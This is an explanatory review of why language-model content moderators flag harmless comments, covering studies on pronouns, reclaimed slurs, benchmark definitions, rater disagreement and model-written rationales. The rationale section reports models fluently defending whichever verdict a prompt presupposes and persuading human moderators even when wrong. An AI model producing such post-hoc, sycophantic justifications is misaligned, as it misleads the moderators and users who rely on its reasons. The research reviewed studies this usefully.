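If debate had a positive gap in 80% of a model's false positives and a negative gap in 20%, its index would be 0.6. Among the comments the model passed, the split might be 65% to 35%, for an index of 0.3. The contrast would be 0.6 minus 0.3, or 0.3, meaning that the model brings debate into its scenarios more consistently for the comments it wrongly flags than for those it passes. The index counts only the direction of each gap, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as one of 0.4.

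All three models had clearly positive contrasts for debate, conspiracy and politics. The contrasts were weak for workplace and healthcare and negative for education. Among the eight added topics, contrasts were higher for the two political parties than for the racial and gender groups. GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest contrasts on debate, conspiracy and politics, although it made far fewer errors than the other two models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's contrasts were the closest to zero. Wang and colleagues infer that a more advanced model can make fewer mistakes and still have sharper biases.

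That inference is weak, partly because the 17 topics came from the false positives themselves. Topics common in a model's false-positive scenarios will tend to score higher in those scenarios than in the comments it passed, as Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge. The problem is worse for comparisons between models. Politics was included only because it was prominent in GPT-4 Turbo's scenarios, and debate and conspiracy were each prominent in its scenarios and those of one other model. So it is unsurprising that GPT-4 Turbo scores highest on these three. The results for political parties are better evidence because the researchers chose those topics themselves.

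The comments that a model flags also differ from the ones it passes. "Silence would suit you better" is a retort, and a person asked to imagine its setting would probably think of an argument too. The model may therefore have understood the comment correctly and flagged it because it sounds hostile, without any bias about debates. Subtracting the topic's relevance to the comment doesn't correct for this, because the comment implies an argument without using any words about one.

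### Adding a topic and a speaker

Wang and colleagues tested whether topics affect verdicts. They put a short introduction before each of 5,000 benign comments from Civil Comments and asked the models for toxicity ratings. The comments stayed the same, so any change in the false positive rate must come from the introduction.

| Introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
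| In a discussion about something, someone commented: | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| In a discussion about workplace, a colleague commented: | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| In a discussion about politics, a politician commented: | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| In a discussion about politics, a Democrat commented: | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented: | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

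The politician introduction raised every model's false positive rate, and each increase was more than twice its standard error, so the framing influences verdicts. The workplace introduction lowered Llama's rate from 5.56% to 5.02%, which fits the idea that models react to politics in particular rather than to added context in general.

The effects are small in absolute terms. For GPT-4 Turbo, false alarms rose from 30 with the neutral introduction to 43 with the politician. The largest change in the experiment was 1.16 percentage points, for GPT-3.5 Turbo with a Republican speaker. But the experiment may understate the role of politics, because the comments come from news sites and the models may have treated them as part of a political discussion even with the neutral introduction.

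A bigger problem is that the introductions change the speaker as well as the topic. Three of them name the same topic, politics, yet give different results. With a Democrat speaking, GPT-4 Turbo's rate was the same as with the neutral introduction. If politics alone raised the rate, it should have done so here too, unless naming a Democrat canceled the effect. The difference between the Democrat and Republican rows can only come from the speaker, and it has the same direction in all three models. The experiment is therefore better evidence of bias about the speaker than about the topic.

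A comment's actual toxicity can also depend on who says it. A remark that is harmless between strangers may be contemptuous when a politician says it to a voter. The human raters judged the comments only without the introductions, so some of the additional flags may be correct.

The experiment also contradicts the ranking from the scenario test. GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest associations in that test, but the politician raised its rate the least, by 0.26 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the weakest associations, but its rate rose the most, by 0.90 points, and nearly doubled. If the scenario test measured what causes the flags, the order should have been reversed. Topic and speaker cues probably cause some false alarms, but the scenario test is a poor guide to how many they cause or which models are most affected.

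### The word "you"

"Yes you are." and "Silence would suit you better" both address someone directly. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested whether language models react to this. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, which are much newer than Wang and colleagues' models. Haiku labelled 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments, and Sonnet labelled a 5% sample. Both models were given the same question that the original human raters had answered, with the options "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic".

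Haiku wrongly flagged 18.8% of the benign comments and Sonnet 23.2%. A single human rater, judged against the majority of the other raters, wrongly flagged 6.5%. The models' error rates rose with the number of second-person words, such as "you" and "your". Haiku flagged 12.1% of benign comments with none of these words and 50.9% of those with four or more. Sonnet flagged 16.5% and 51.5%. The human rater's rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

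Comments that say "you" might simply be ruder, so Yue and Vance changed only the pronouns. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among clearly benign comments deep in a reply thread, replacing "you" with "they" cut Haiku's false positive rate from 28.4% to 19.5% and Sonnet's from 33.6% to 21.9%. The reverse change, on comments that said "they", raised Haiku's rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

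Mechanical replacement can produce odd sentences, and the oddness alone might affect the verdict. To check this, Yue and Vance had Sonnet paraphrase each comment twice, once addressing the person as "you" and once in the third person. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the first set and 18.1% of the second, almost the same difference as before.

Changing a pronoun can also make a comment less offensive. "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" insults the reader, while the version with "they" insults someone else. No rater had called the original toxic, but no one rated the edited version. A separate comparison by Yue and Vance reduces this concern. It included only comments in which no rater reported any toxicity, insult, obscenity or threat, and Haiku's false positive rate still rose from 8.3% for those with no second-person words to 42.9% for those with four or more. Most of these comments presumably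 contain no offensive terms, so they resemble the comments Wang and colleagues wanted to explain.

This is stronger evidence than the introductions provide, because the edits are smaller, work in both directions, and have effects several times larger. But "you" explains only some of the false alarms. When Yue and Vance replaced it in every comment of the 5% sample, Haiku's overall false positive rate fell from 18.8% to 15.8% and Sonnet's from 23.2% to 19.2%, so about five sixths of each model's false alarms remained.

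Many of the remaining false alarms occur because the models have a lower threshold than people for calling a comment toxic. Haiku called 22% of all comments toxic and Sonnet 27%, compared with 7.6% for the human majority. When Yue and Vance asked for ratings from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many comments as people had, both models' false positive rates fell to about 5%, but the models caught fewer than 40% of the toxic comments. Even at this stricter threshold, Haiku, Sonnet and five open language models still flagged benign comments with four or more second-person words, such as "you", at least three times as often as those with none.

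The link to Wang and colleagues' results is speculative but plausible. A short comment addressed to "you" sounds like part of an argument, so a model asked to imagine the comment's setting will often describe a debate. If the same model also tends to flag comments that say "you", debates will be common in the scenarios for its false positives, even if the idea of a debate doesn't affect the verdict. Neither team tested this, but it could be tested by repeating the scenario test on comments with their pronouns changed.

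### Do context and instructions help?

If a model over-reacts to "you" because it doesn't know who is being addressed, showing it the conversation should help. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this when they had GPT-3.5 moderate Reddit comments according to each community's rules. They retested the comments it had misjudged, this time including the comment each one replied to, and this corrected 40% of the false positives. But they didn't retest comments that GPT-3.5 had judged correctly, so they couldn't tell whether the extra context would cause new errors.

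When Yue and Vance included the preceding comment with every reply, Haiku's false positive rate among replies rose from about 19% to 27.5%. Context had the opposite effect on human raters. An earlier team had collected new labels for about 9,900 of these replies from raters who could see the preceding comment. Those raters called 1.2% of the replies toxic, while the original raters, who had seen each reply alone, called 7.2% toxic.

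Changing the pronouns also made less difference when the preceding comment was visible. Haiku still flagged replies more often the deeper they were in a thread, and removing "you" from both comments eliminated only a quarter of this distortion. Yue and Vance conclude that the models, when shown an exchange, respond to more than the pronoun. They don't identify what else, but disagreement between the two speakers is an obvious candidate.

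Replies deeper in a thread say "you" more often, so Haiku's labels make discussions look increasingly toxic as they go on, by 0.93 percentage points per level of reply, while the human labels show a slight decline. Telling the model that addressing someone directly is not by itself toxic made this false trend stronger, and so did letting it reason at length before answering.

Yue and Vance tested only two commercial models, both Claude models, and other recent models behave differently. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares several on a random set of posts, of which human annotators flagged 2.4%. The policy covers more than toxicity, so the figures measure over-flagging in general. Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6% of the posts with every version of the prompt. Gemma 3 flagged 28.1% when the prompt illustrated the policy with prototypical examples and 55.1% when it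 used contextual ones. Llama 4's rate rose from 23.1% to 49.2% with the same change. Even if Gemma 3's 55.1% included every post the annotators had flagged, about 96% of its flags would be wrong.

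## When is a flag an error and when a disagreement about meaning?

A false positive is a mismatch between a detector's output and a human label, but the detector isn't always wrong. If it flags a friendly use of a slur as an attack, it has misinterpreted the text. If it flags "You are human garbage" in a test of hate speech, it may have correctly identified an insult but applied a broader definition than the test does. If it flags "Silence would suit you better", many people would agree, although the comment is labeled benign in the dataset. A better model or more context could reduce misinterpretations, and a clearer policy could settle which definition applies, but people would still disagree about some comments.

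### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are hard to interpret because the same word can express contempt in one post and affection in another. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested nine detectors on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (the slur against gay men) and the b-word. At least five members of the targeted community had labelled each post. Chance and Chang used the majority label, which was "reclaimed" for about 59% of the posts, and treated all other uses as derogatory. The detectors were four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and Perspective.

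They measured agreement between detectors and annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

An agreement score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is chance level. Across the three slurs, the detectors scored between −0.10 and 0.30, and they did best on the b-word. On the n-word, every score was negative except Llama 3's, which was 0.04. Always answering "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only with a longer prompt that defined the two labels.

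Some of this disagreement comes from different instructions rather than misreading. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group. The basic prompt did not include this assumption, so a model could reasonably treat a post as an attack if it would be one coming from an outsider. The longer prompt included it. With that prompt, GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 moved closer to the annotators, while Llama 3 and WildChat moved further away. Because the longer prompt added the definitions and the assumption at once, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

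WildGuard had the most extreme result, flagging every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. Its accuracy of 0.37 implies that it passed only about a dozen of the 300 posts. But the Allen Institute for AI built WildGuard to check exchanges between people and chatbots. It classifies whether a user's request is harmful, whether the chatbot's response is harmful, and whether that response is a refusal. A post that greets a friend with a slur contains no request, so asking whether it is a harmful request makes little sense. Chance and Chang counted "harmful request" as "derogatory", although WildGuard's task does not include judging whether a post is derogatory.

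The result is therefore little evidence of how well WildGuard does its intended job. It is still a good reason not to use WildGuard on social media posts, where it would suppress all the reclaimed speech in this collection. Chance and Chang included WildGuard because platforms increasingly reuse moderation systems outside the setting they were designed for.

The moderation systems' written policies also affect what counts as a mistake. Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of sensitive personal characteristics. A friendly use of a slur within a group doesn't do that, yet Llama Guard 3 often flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word and usually assigned them to the same hate category as derogatory uses. Those flags are errors by its own policy. ShieldGemma's policy is less clear because it explicitly prohibits racial slurs but allows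 positive references to a protected group, so flagging a reclaimed racial slur could be defensible under that policy.

### What an added exemption changed

ShieldGemma's policy is part of its prompt, so Chance and Chang could edit it. They added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma returns the probability that a text violates the policy, and they counted anything above 0.5 as "derogatory" and the rest as "reclaimed". Its F1 score for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. F1 combines precision and recall:

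F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here, recall is the share of reclaimed posts that ShieldGemma passed, and precision is the share of passed posts that were reclaimed.

The improvement came mostly from leniency toward both kinds of use. On average, the added statement lowered the violation probability by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The difference suggests some ability to tell the uses apart, but it doesn't hold for every slur. For the n-word, the probabilities fell by almost the same amount, 0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, they fell more for derogatory uses (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02).

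Leniency raises F1 in this collection because most of the posts are reclaimed. A program that passed every post would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.59, for an F1 of 0.74, which is higher than ShieldGemma's score with the exemption. A drop of 0.13 changes the verdict only for posts that originally scored between 0.50 and 0.63. A moderator could get much the same effect by leaving the policy alone and raising the threshold to about 0.6, and would miss as much abuse.

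### Quoting hate to oppose it

Counterspeech poses a similar problem, since it often repeats the words it objects to. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) on the 3,728 sentences of HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech detectors. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful sentences) above 0.95. Yet MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it, or about 16%.

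These errors were spread evenly across the groups that the quoted hate targeted, so they don't reflect a bias about any one group. They may not be misreadings either. MiniMax could have missed that the hateful words were a quotation, but its stated reasons often mention the quotation, which suggests that it detected the quotation and counted the words as hate anyway. If so, the model is applying its own rule that repeating hate counts as hate. A policy that exempts quotation might correct this, though Wang and Song did not test one.

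### Errors that every model makes

When several models make the same mistake, the cause may lie in the benchmark's definition. Wang and Song found 26 sentences in HateCheck that all four models got wrong, nearly ten times the roughly 2.7 expected by chance. They calculated the expected number from each model's error rate within each of HateCheck's categories. If four models each misjudged a random 10% of the sentences in a category, for example, all four would misjudge a given sentence only once in 10,000 cases.

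Of the 26 sentences, 24 were personal abuse or attacks on targets that are not protected groups, such as "She should be killed." The models labeled them hateful, but HateCheck counts abuse as hate speech only if it targets a protected group, or targets members of one because they belong to it. Most of the 24 would be correct flags under Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and few moderators would want to leave them online. They count as false positives here because the two definitions differ.

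The standard prompt also did not define hate speech. It named hate speech as the task and gave two permitted labels. Wang and Song later added HateCheck's definition, but only for sentences that exist in identical versions for seven protected groups. Those sentences do not include abuse of individuals, so it remains unknown whether the definition would have corrected these errors.

With HateCheck's definition in the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had previously caught. HateCheck labels attacks on immigrants as hateful, but its definition lists national and ethnic origin without mentioning immigration status. The benchmark counts the 13 misses as failures, although Hy4's answers fit the definition more closely than the benchmark's labels do.

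Shared errors can point to doubtful labels as well. Wang and Song ran the same models on about 4,900 movie reviews, half of which people had edited to reverse the sentiment. All four models misjudged the same 170 texts, compared with 0.14 expected by chance. Almost half of the 170 were negative reviews edited to be positive, and the models' reasons pointed to negativity or sarcasm that the edits had left in. Some of the edited reviews may be less positive than their labels indicate.

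### Why groups have different false positive rates

A benchmark's choice of sentences can also make a model look more biased than it is. GLM flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's non-hateful sentences about Black people but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. However, HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups, and these accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that GLM has the same fault as Jigsaw's early classifier, which reacted to the word "gay" in harmless sentences.

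Wang and Song therefore repeated the comparison with 96 non-hateful templates that have a version for each of seven groups and differ only in the group's name. For each group, they calculated

excess error = average over templates of (error on that group's version − average error on the other six versions)

GLM's excess of false positives on sentences about Black people was 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8), based on at most five false positives. Most of the other gaps in false positives also shrank towards zero once the wording was the same.

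For these four models, a group's name alone seldom triggers a false alarm, which is an improvement on the classifiers of 2017. But if members of one group use reclaimed slurs more often than others do, a detector that flags those slurs will still silence them more often, even if it reacts identically to every group's name. The controlled comparison explains the gap between groups, but the gap can still do harm. The comparison also covers only short, artificial English sentences and four models from Chinese developers.

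### The same text under different criteria

Writing a definition into the prompt should settle which one a model applies. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether it does by having models judge the same text under three criteria, each in a separate prompt:

- **Wording:** whether the text contains prominent offensive language, leaving aside mild, joking or quoted uses unless they are severe, repeated or dominant.
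- **Intent:** whether the author means harm, as opposed to quoting, criticising or reporting it.
- **Actionable detail:** whether the text itself gives methods or steps for causing harm.

The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the texts came from four moderation datasets, including 20,000 from Civil Comments. Under the wording criterion, the models made far more false positives than misses. On Civil Comments, they caught 83% to 94% of the violations, but their accuracy was only 57% to 63%. Under the intent criterion, they made more misses than false positives and caught only 25% to 62% of the violations.

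Zhang and colleagues then looked at texts that violate one criterion but not another. A comment full of swearing but without hostility, for example, should be flagged for wording but not for intent. On Civil Comments, the models got both verdicts right for 42% to 74% of such texts, with GPT-5.2 the best and Qwen the worst. They did much worse when the two criteria were intent and actionable detail, getting both verdicts right for only 6% to 17% of such texts in ToxicChat, a collection of messages to chatbots. One user asked, "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" The question suggests harmful intent but contains no instructions, yet Llama flagged it under both criteria.

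The exact figures depend on how the researchers made the labels. No dataset had a human label for each criterion, so GPT-4.1 scored every text from 0 to 10 on six features, and fixed rules turned the scores into labels. A text violated the wording criterion if its score for sensitive language was above 2. A model with a slightly lower threshold for "prominent" would therefore produce many apparent false positives. The rule also had no separate test for quotation or joking, although the criterion exempts both.

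Five people checked 200 deliberately difficult examples. Pairs of them agreed on 70% of the verdicts for wording, 71% for intent and 83% for actionable detail, and the majority verdict matched the derived labels in 82%, 84% and 98% of cases. A model that always gave the majority verdict would therefore have scored about 82% on wording in that sample. Unless the labels for Civil Comments are much worse, label noise doesn't explain accuracy of around 60%. Some of the errors are the models' own, and a model's verdict doesn't necessarily follow from the definition in its prompt.

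### When people disagree

One of GPT-4 Turbo's false positives in the study by Wang and colleagues is "Silence would suit you better". It comes from Civil Comments, which defines toxicity much as Jigsaw does, and telling a person to be silent seems to meet that definition. Another false positive, "doubtful any brain damage will be noticeable", would be a joke if it were about a television character but an insult if it were aimed at another commenter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets may contain occasional labelling errors. Alternatively, the raters may have been split and the label recorded only the majority view.

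Suppose ten people rate two comments for toxicity. None of them calls the first toxic, and four call the second toxic. By majority vote, both comments are benign. If a detector flags both, the two flags count equally as false positives, even though four of the ten raters would agree with the second.

People therefore have false positive rates too. Yue and Vance found a rate of 6.5% for single raters on Civil Comments. In Wang and colleagues' sample from the same collection, GPT-4o's overall rate with the yes/no question was 7.5%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples and questions, but it suggests that GPT-4o's rate alone does not prove that the model is unusually sensitive.

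Whether a flag is an error or a disagreement about meaning depends on whether people disagree about the comment. Disagreement among raters does not explain all of the newer Claude models' flags. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5 often flagged comments that used "you" repeatedly, even when no rater had reported any toxicity. Those flags are errors even if one dissenting rater is enough to justify a flag.

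Training annotators and giving them detailed rules reduces disagreement but doesn't remove it. Tonneau and colleagues had three trained native speakers sort each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral according to a codebook based on Twitter's own policy. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. In one part of the data, they counted the votes for 423 tweets that at least one annotator had called hateful:

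| Annotators who called the tweet hateful | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 169 | 40% |
| Two of three | 151 | 36% |
| All three | 103 | 24% |

Under a simple majority vote, the 169 tweets in the top row would count as not hateful. If a detector flagged one of them, that would count as a false positive, even though a trained annotator had also labelled the tweet hateful. The lead researcher reviewed every tweet with at least one vote for "hateful". That makes the labels more consistent, but it does so by giving one person's reading extra weight.

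Researchers can also keep annotators' disagreement in the data. Chance and Chang compared Omni-Moderation's scores with the share of community members who had called each use of a slur derogatory. If 40% of them had, a score near 0.4 would reflect their division better than either a flag or a pass. Reclaimed uses often scored higher than the share of members who had called them derogatory, while many derogatory uses of the b-word had hate scores near zero. The scores measure hate and harassment rather than derogation itself, so they need not match the shares exactly. Still, the errors in both directions suggest that raising or lowering a single threshold would not fix the problem.

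### What this means for automatic removal

A platform that removes posts automatically has to choose a threshold, whatever causes the false alarms. Tonneau and colleagues' classifiers did not achieve both high precision and high recall at any threshold, and their precision was low even among the highest-scoring tweets.

The reason is that the highest-scoring tweets include a lot of abuse that the policy permits. Among the top 0.5% by hate score, 38% were offensive but not hateful, on average across languages. In a stream of 10,000 tweets, the top 0.5% is 50 tweets, of which 19 would be merely offensive. Only about half of the 29 hateful tweets in such a stream rank in the top 320, so the top 50 can contain at most about 15. Even this strict threshold would therefore give a precision of no more than about 30% while missing at least half of the hate. (Results for individual languages vary widely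 around these averages.)

The other false positives included tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, and tweets whose meaning depended on context or spelling. Better models may learn to recognise quotation, but Tonneau and colleagues expect the overlap between offensive and hateful language to keep limiting precision, because people agree only moderately on the boundary between the two.

They conclude that software should rank posts and people should decide what to remove. In their simulation, three moderators independently review each tweet, starting with those that combine a high hate score with a lot of early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this would prevent 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages studied.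 The three reviews are meant to limit human error, but the study's annotators also worked in threes and often disagreed, so some removals would still be open to dispute.

One way to reduce human review is to accept the model's verdict when it is confident and send only the doubtful cases to people. Wang and Song's results suggest that this would work for some models but not others. For GLM, a randomly chosen correct verdict had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen error about 93% of the time. For MiniMax the figure was 78%, and 84% of its errors had a stated confidence of at least 0.9, so moderators who reviewed only verdicts below that level would miss most of its mistakes.

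Chance and Chang propose dividing the work by type of content instead. Software would decide only cases where the meaning doesn't depend on who is speaking, and people would review the rest, including reclaimed slurs. Tonneau and colleagues add that a platform can show a post to fewer people instead of deleting it. Each false alarm would then do less harm, although the post's author might never learn about it.

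## How are models asked to justify a flag, and what do they say?

Moderators who review a flag and users who appeal one want to know the reason for it. A language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any flag, including a false alarm. How that reason relates to the verdict depends partly on how the model is asked for it.

### Three ways to ask for a reason

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on what comes before it. The order of the verdict and the rationale therefore limits which of them can influence the other. Three kinds of prompt are common:

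| Prompt | Example instruction | What fixes the verdict | Could the rationale have caused the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | "Is this comment toxic? Answer, then explain." | The model, before the rationale | No |
| Reasons first | "Discuss whether this comment is toxic, then answer." | The model, after the rationale | Yes, but it need not have |
| Presupposed verdict | "Explain why the following comment is toxic." | Whoever wrote the prompt | No |

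Take the harmless comment "Yes you are." and call the comment x, the verdict y and the rationale e. (The outputs below are invented.)

With the verdict-first prompt, a model might generate "Toxic. This is a hostile retort." It draws the verdict from p(y | x), the probability of each verdict given the comment, and then the rationale from p(e | x, y), the probability of each rationale given the comment and the verdict. This post-hoc rationale can't have caused the verdict. It may still describe the cause correctly, because whatever led to the verdict may also shape the rationale. But if the verdict had been "not toxic", the model would have justified that instead, perhaps by suggesting that the writer was reassuring a friend.

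With the reasons-first prompt, the model samples the rationale from p(e | x) and then the verdict from p(y | x, e). It might generate "The comment contradicts someone without giving an argument, which suggests a quarrel. Toxic." The remark about a quarrel could have affected the verdict. But if the model outputs "toxic" with a probability of 0.9 after any reasons, including ones that describe the comment as friendly, then p(y | x, e) is the same for every e, and the reasons have no effect on the verdict even though they come first.

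When the prompt presupposes the verdict, it tells the model that the comment is toxic and asks why. The model draws its rationale from p(e | x, y = toxic), whatever verdict it would have reached itself. It might generate "The comment is toxic because it taunts the other person" even if it would not have flagged the comment. The answer is therefore no evidence that the model would flag the comment, or of why it would.

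Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish two senses of faithfulness that fit these cases. Reasoning is causally faithful if the verdict depends on it. An explanation is explanatorily faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached the verdict, even if it was written afterward. In their experiments, which were not about toxicity, models tended to be more confident in verdicts that followed an explanation, which suggests that reasons given first have some influence.

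*ExPO-HM* (2025) tested models on hateful memes and found that those trained in standard ways to explain before giving a verdict were almost always less accurate than a model trained to give the verdict directly. The explanations may not have caused the lower accuracy, because the models also differed in how they were trained.

### Defending a verdict that someone else chose

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) show that a model will readily justify either verdict. They asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and, separately, why it was not. One tweet that annotators had labelled non-hateful began "maybe ban the nazis before u wanna worry about me tweeting". GPT-3 explained that the tweet was hateful because it played down the severity of Nazi ideology, and that it was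 not hateful because it simply suggested dealing with Nazis first. At most one of these explanations can match GPT-3's own verdict, which the researchers never asked for.

Another version of the prompt included "Let's think step-by-step". The output looks like a chain of thought, but the question still set the verdict in advance, so the steps could only lead up to it.

They then had American crowdworkers, 2,400 in all, rate the tweets for hatefulness from 1 to 5. Different people saw the tweets with no explanation, with one explanation, or with both side by side. For the version without step-by-step reasoning, the average ratings were:

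| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled non-hateful | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

A one-sided explanation could make a harmless tweet seem worse or a hateful one seem milder. Showing both sides hardly changed the averages, although individual tweets still changed category.

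Wang, Hee and colleagues also report that explanations led raters to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority verdict of three raters who saw an explanation differed from that of three others who did not. This figure is less reliable than the averages because panels that small will disagree about some tweets even if neither sees an explanation.

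Models' tendency to defend a given verdict can also be useful for training. In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) exploited this "sycophantic tendency", as they call it, by having two open models explain why posts deserved incorrect labels. They then trained the models to prefer explanations of the correct labels. Separately, they gave both models the correct label for 384 posts and asked for explanations. The models kept to that label for 342 posts, or 89%. They might have reached many of these labels unaided, but supplying the label probably made a difference, since even a version trained on more examples had an average F1 of only 0.64 when classifying posts from the same dataset on its own.

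### Asking for a group and a stereotype

Some developers ask models for specific pieces of information instead of free prose. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known form for this. It records whether a post is offensive, whether its author meant to offend, whether it is lewd and whether it targets a group. If the post targets a group, further fields record which group, what the post implies about it and whether the author seems to belong to it. For "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", the group is women and the implied statement is that women are less qualified. For a fan's post that praises a music video and swears for emphasis, the answers are all "no" and the later fields stay empty.

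The researchers used about 45,000 posts that crowdworkers had annotated to train GPT and GPT-2, two early language models, to fill in the form. This is a verdict-first method, because the models always generated the offensiveness field before the group and the implied statement. GPT-2 identified offensive posts fairly well, with an F1 of 0.79, but the models were poor at spelling out the implied statements. They could also give contradictory answers, such as marking a post as inoffensive but also as offensive to a group.

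A structured rationale is easier to check than free prose because a moderator can quickly see whether the comment concerns the named group. But when a model wrongly flags a harmless comment as an attack on a group, some fields have no correct answer, and the model has to name a group and make up a stereotype to fill them.

### What explanations do to moderators

In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested whether such explanations help people moderate. They extended the form to harmless posts, so that a swearing-filled complaint about the rain could get the explanation "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate". They had 454 crowdworkers act as moderators and judge 30 posts each. Ten posts were easy. A trained classifier had got the other 20 wrong, missing ten that were subtly toxic and flagging ten that were harmless. The researchers kept only posts whose correct label they considered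 clear.

The participants chose between allowing a post, allowing it with a mild restriction, showing it behind a warning, and blocking it. The researchers counted the first two choices as "non-toxic" and the last two as "toxic". They randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions: no explanation, only the name of the targeted group, a full explanation generated by GPT-3.5, or a full explanation written by the researchers. GPT-3.5 gave its verdict before naming the group and writing the explanation, but participants did not see the verdict.

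The table gives the share of correct judgements. The figures for no explanation follow from the gains that the researchers report for expert explanations.

| Posts | No explanation | GPT-3.5's explanation | Expert explanation | GPT-3.5 explanations that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 56.9% | 56.4% | 64.1% | 6 of 10 |
| Harmless but toxic-looking | 72.4% | 77.7% | 80.1% | 9 of 10 |
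| All 30 | 75.7% | 77.4% | 80.4% | 25 of 30 |

On the harmless posts, expert explanations cut the participants' false alarms from about 28% to 20%, and GPT-3.5's explanations cut them to 22%. The researchers describe the results for these posts as less significant than those for the toxic ones. For GPT-3.5 on subtly toxic posts, the abstract reports a gain of 2.4 percentage points, but the accuracies in the table imply a loss of half a point.

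GPT-3.5's explanations influenced participants both when they were right and when they were wrong. Without help, 39.7% of participants flagged a post that demeaned transgender people, and with GPT-3.5's correct explanation, 60.2% did. When GPT-3.5 wrongly explained that another toxic post was harmless, the share of participants who judged that post correctly fell from 55.4% to 39.8%. The researchers chose these two posts as illustrations, so the effects may be larger than usual. Participants do not seem to have noticed how often GPT-3.5 was wrong. Of those who saw its explanations, 77.1% agreed that the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78.1% of those who saw the experts' explanations.

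The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the reasons from that of the verdict. An explanation such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate" gives a moderator both, and no condition showed a correct verdict by itself. The group-only condition comes closest. It displayed a group for posts that GPT-3.5 classified as toxic and "N/A" for the rest. This did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the reasons matter. But the display reflected GPT-3.5's errors, and participants may not have realised that "N/A" meant "harmless". It also slowed people down as much as the full explanations did, by about four seconds per post.

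The expert explanations helped most, yet they can't be faithful to any model's verdict, since people wrote them.

### GPT's reasons for its own false alarms

Wang and colleagues, who reported the flag on "Yes you are.", asked a GPT model to explain its own mistakes. Their prompt began "Explain why the following comment is toxic" and asked for a vivid, concise description of the likely commenter and situation. GPT's explanation for "Can you read?" was that it probably came from someone "intending to belittle or mock another person's understanding or intelligence". Its explanation for "I hope you have no children in school" was a possible attempt to insult someone's parenting or intelligence. The researchers call such explanations generic and uninformative.

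The prompt may have produced much of this uniformity. It presupposed that the comment was toxic, which left GPT no room to answer that "Can you read?" might be a sincere question or that the flag was a mistake. It also included an example answer, in which "Stop confusing liberals with facts" is toxic because a conservative engaging in online bullying very likely wrote it. Both of GPT's answers follow this example closely, repeating "The comment" and "is toxic because" and guessing about the writer.

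The evidence for vagueness also consists of examples. Wang and colleagues do not report how many explanations they read, what they counted as vague, or whether people given the same instruction would have been more specific. The answer about "Can you read?" isn't especially vague, since most people who found the question rude would probably explain it the same way.

A generic answer can still be faithful. GPT may well have flagged "Can you read?" because it resembles remarks that belittle people. It may also have reacted to the word "you", as Yue and Vance later found with two Claude models. The explanation would then leave out part of the cause. Changing the question to "Can they read?" and asking for a new verdict would help distinguish these possibilities, but Wang and colleagues did not run that test on their examples.

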